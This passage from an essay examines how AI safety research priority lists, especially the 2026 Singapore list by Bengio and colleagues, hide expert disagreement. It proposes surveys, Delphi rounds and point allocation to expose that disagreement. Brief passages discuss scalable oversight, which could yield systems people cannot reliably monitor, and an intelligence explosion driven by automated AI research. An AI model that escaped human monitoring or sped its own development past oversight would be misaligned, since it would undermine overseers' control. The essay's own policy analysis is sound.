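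A smaller change concerns research on "scalable oversight", in which weaker AI systems or people supervise more capable AI systems. In 2025, Song and colleagues described one line of this research as "promising" and cited a paper by Engels and three co-authors as an example. Engels and two of the co-authors contributed to the list, and one of those two, Max Tegmark, was also a committee member and writing coordinator. The 2026 list still cites the paper but describes the same line of research only as "another approach".

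There is nothing improper about experts recommending work that they know well, and a small field can hardly avoid it. But without a count of supporters, readers can't tell whether "promising" was the opinion of a hundred people or of a few who were close to the work. Even with both editions side by side, they can't find out:

- which proposals participants made that never reached the published text;
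- how many participants support each item, and how strongly;
- in what order they would fund the items, or how they would divide a budget;
- who objected to an item, and why.

The coordinators could have supplied some of this with little extra work. Participants commented in writing, so a table of rejected proposals, with a one-line reason for each, would not have required another meeting.

### Measurement as common ground

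Lists of this kind may still be valuable for getting people who disagree to work on the same problem. Bommasani (2025) defends this idea in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, which proposes that NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference, should organise the search for consensus. He expects critics to reply that AI researchers disagree too much about fundamentals, and he accepts that the disagreement is immense. He notes that some experts claim AI will entirely displace human labour by 2027, while others consider it an important but normal technology.

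He answers that such people can still want the same tools. Researchers who disagree about whether present or future harms matter more can both use better ways of measuring what AI systems do. They can also agree on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty before they agree on the answer. His example is the marginal risk of openly released models. Many experts agree that this is the right thing to evaluate but disagree about how large it is.

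That example also shows a weakness in the argument, because experts can agree on a term and still disagree about how to apply it. Two experts who both want to measure marginal risk may choose different baselines and reach opposite conclusions, as the earlier case of twenty successive releases illustrated.

Agreement on thresholds has the same weakness, because it is easier to agree that a threshold should exist than to agree on what it should be. Both Singapore lists give carefully defined risk thresholds as their first example of work in which rival companies and countries have a common interest. Bommasani describes how experts disagree about one kind of threshold, a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Some think such limits are useful if regulators design them well, others think regulators should avoid them because they indicate risk so poorly, and a third group would use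 them only in combination with better indicators. Disputes about the Singapore thresholds may differ in detail, since those thresholds determine when a risk demands action, whereas limits on computing power determine which developers a law applies to.

Disagreement is harder to handle when an item's value depends on a disputed forecast. In the 2026 list, Bengio and colleagues ask researchers to assess "how plausible and how imminent" an unmanageable intelligence explosion is, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which speed it up further. Researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about this prospect, and academics were more sceptical than company staff. Bengio and colleagues note that there are not yet even basic measures of how far developers have automated AI research. They suggest tracking how work is divided between people and AI, and whether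 automated safety research keeps pace with automated work on capabilities.

Bommasani's argument applies well to these measures. People who expect an explosion want them for early warning, and sceptics want them because they expect the figures to confirm their view. Economists with no opinion on the matter would also find them useful.

However, the measures might not bring the two sides closer. Suppose they show that AI can instantly do work that used to take up 80% of researchers' time, while the other 20% takes people as long as before. Research can then go at most 1 / 0.2 = 5 times as fast. A sceptic who thinks the remaining tasks will be hard to automate will conclude that the acceleration has a ceiling. Someone who expects the human share to fall to 1% will expect a hundredfold acceleration (1 / 0.01 = 100). Both accept the 80% figure but disagree about the future of the last 20%, so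 a funder would learn more by tracking which tasks people still do and how quickly that share is shrinking.

Experts are less likely to agree on an item when it requires action. Bengio and colleagues also propose "red lines" for the automation of AI research, and secure infrastructure that would let outside authorities learn how developers use their most powerful models internally. Companies would immediately have to commit some staff time and risk exposing trade secrets. An expert who expects an explosion within two years might fund this before anything else, while one who expects it in thirty years, if ever, might wait because tools designed for today's systems could be obsolete by then. Both could still agree to list the item, but they would give a minister opposite advice about next year's budget.

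For some items, experts may disagree about whether the research does more good than harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that scalable oversight could increase risks if developers use it to build systems that people can no longer monitor reliably. An expert who thinks developers will build such systems anyway has good reason to support the research, while one who thinks the lack of oversight methods is holding developers back has good reason to oppose it. These experts would disagree about whether the item belongs on the list at all, whereas both experts in the first example thought the project on loss of control was worth doing and differed only over its rank.

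### Surveys that rate research areas

Organisers who ask experts to rate every item can publish the disagreement together with the list. *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers 105 research areas and asked 53 specialists how important and how tractable they were. The separate ratings are useful because two people may give an area equally low priority for opposite reasons. One may think the problem matters but can't be solved, while the other thinks it is easy but trivial, so new evidence of progress would change only the first person's mind.

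A long list also leaves fewer experts to rate each area. If each of the 53 experts had rated a quarter of the areas, the average area would have received only about 13 ratings, and two or three people could have moved it far up or down the ranking. The number of ratings therefore needs to appear next to each result.

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative's method for setting health research priorities also measures how much experts agree. Experts judge each proposed research question against several criteria, such as whether a study could answer it and whether the answer would reduce disease. They score each criterion 1 for yes, 0 for no or 0.5 for undecided, and can leave it blank if they don't know enough. The organisers use these scores to calculate each question's priority score and its "average expert agreement", which is the share of experts who gave the most common answer,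 averaged over the criteria.

Suppose 40 experts judge a question against five criteria, and the most common answer on each has 36, 34, 32, 20 and 18 supporters, or 90%, 85%, 80%, 50% and 45%. The average agreement is 70%. This figure is more informative than a priority score alone, but it doesn't show that the experts nearly agree on three criteria and are deeply divided on two. Printing the five shares would show this in one line. If the first criterion is whether researchers could answer the question and the last is whether anyone would benefit, the experts disagree about the value of the research, not its feasibility.

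Without such counts, organisers have to rely on their impressions of colleagues' views, which can be badly wrong. Bommasani cites, as a model for NeurIPS, a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents gave their own opinions and guessed how their colleagues would answer. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average guess was 47%. An organiser with the same impression might have described a minority view as the opinion of half the field.

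### What Delphi studies add

Some ratings in a single-round survey reflect misunderstandings. One expert may rate "interpretability" low because she is thinking of a particular technique that failed, while another rates the whole field. A Delphi study, like the MIT one described earlier, can correct some of these misunderstandings because the experts see each other's reasons before they rate the items again.

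Suppose the middle half of the ratings for a research area runs from 3 to 8 on a nine-point scale in the first round, and from 4 to 8 in the third. Most of the disagreement then remains after two exchanges of arguments. A funder should take the third-round spread more seriously than the first-round spread, because it is less likely to come from misunderstandings.

A Delphi study can also hide dissent through the choice of which items to publish. Organisers often define consensus in advance, for example as at least 75% of experts rating an item 7 or higher. If they publish only the items that meet this standard, readers won't see an item that 60% of the experts consider vital and 40% consider useless. The published list will show no more disagreement than one written by a committee. Organisers can avoid this by publishing the final ratings for every item, including those that fell short of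 the standard.

A quicker option for a meeting like the one in Singapore would be to give each of the 100 or so participants 100 points to divide among the 35 urgent directions of the 2026 list. Giving more points to one direction would leave fewer for the others, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets participants rate everything as very important. The organisers would need to publish the individual answers, because an average would again hide a split between enthusiasts and sceptics.

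Participants would need to see the final list of directions, so the exercise would have to take place after the last round of comments, perhaps online. The organisers would also have to avoid splitting one topic into several directions, because people tend to give some points to each direction and the topic would receive more in total. Publishing the results separately for companies, universities, governments and civil society would show whether a direction's place depends on one of these groups.
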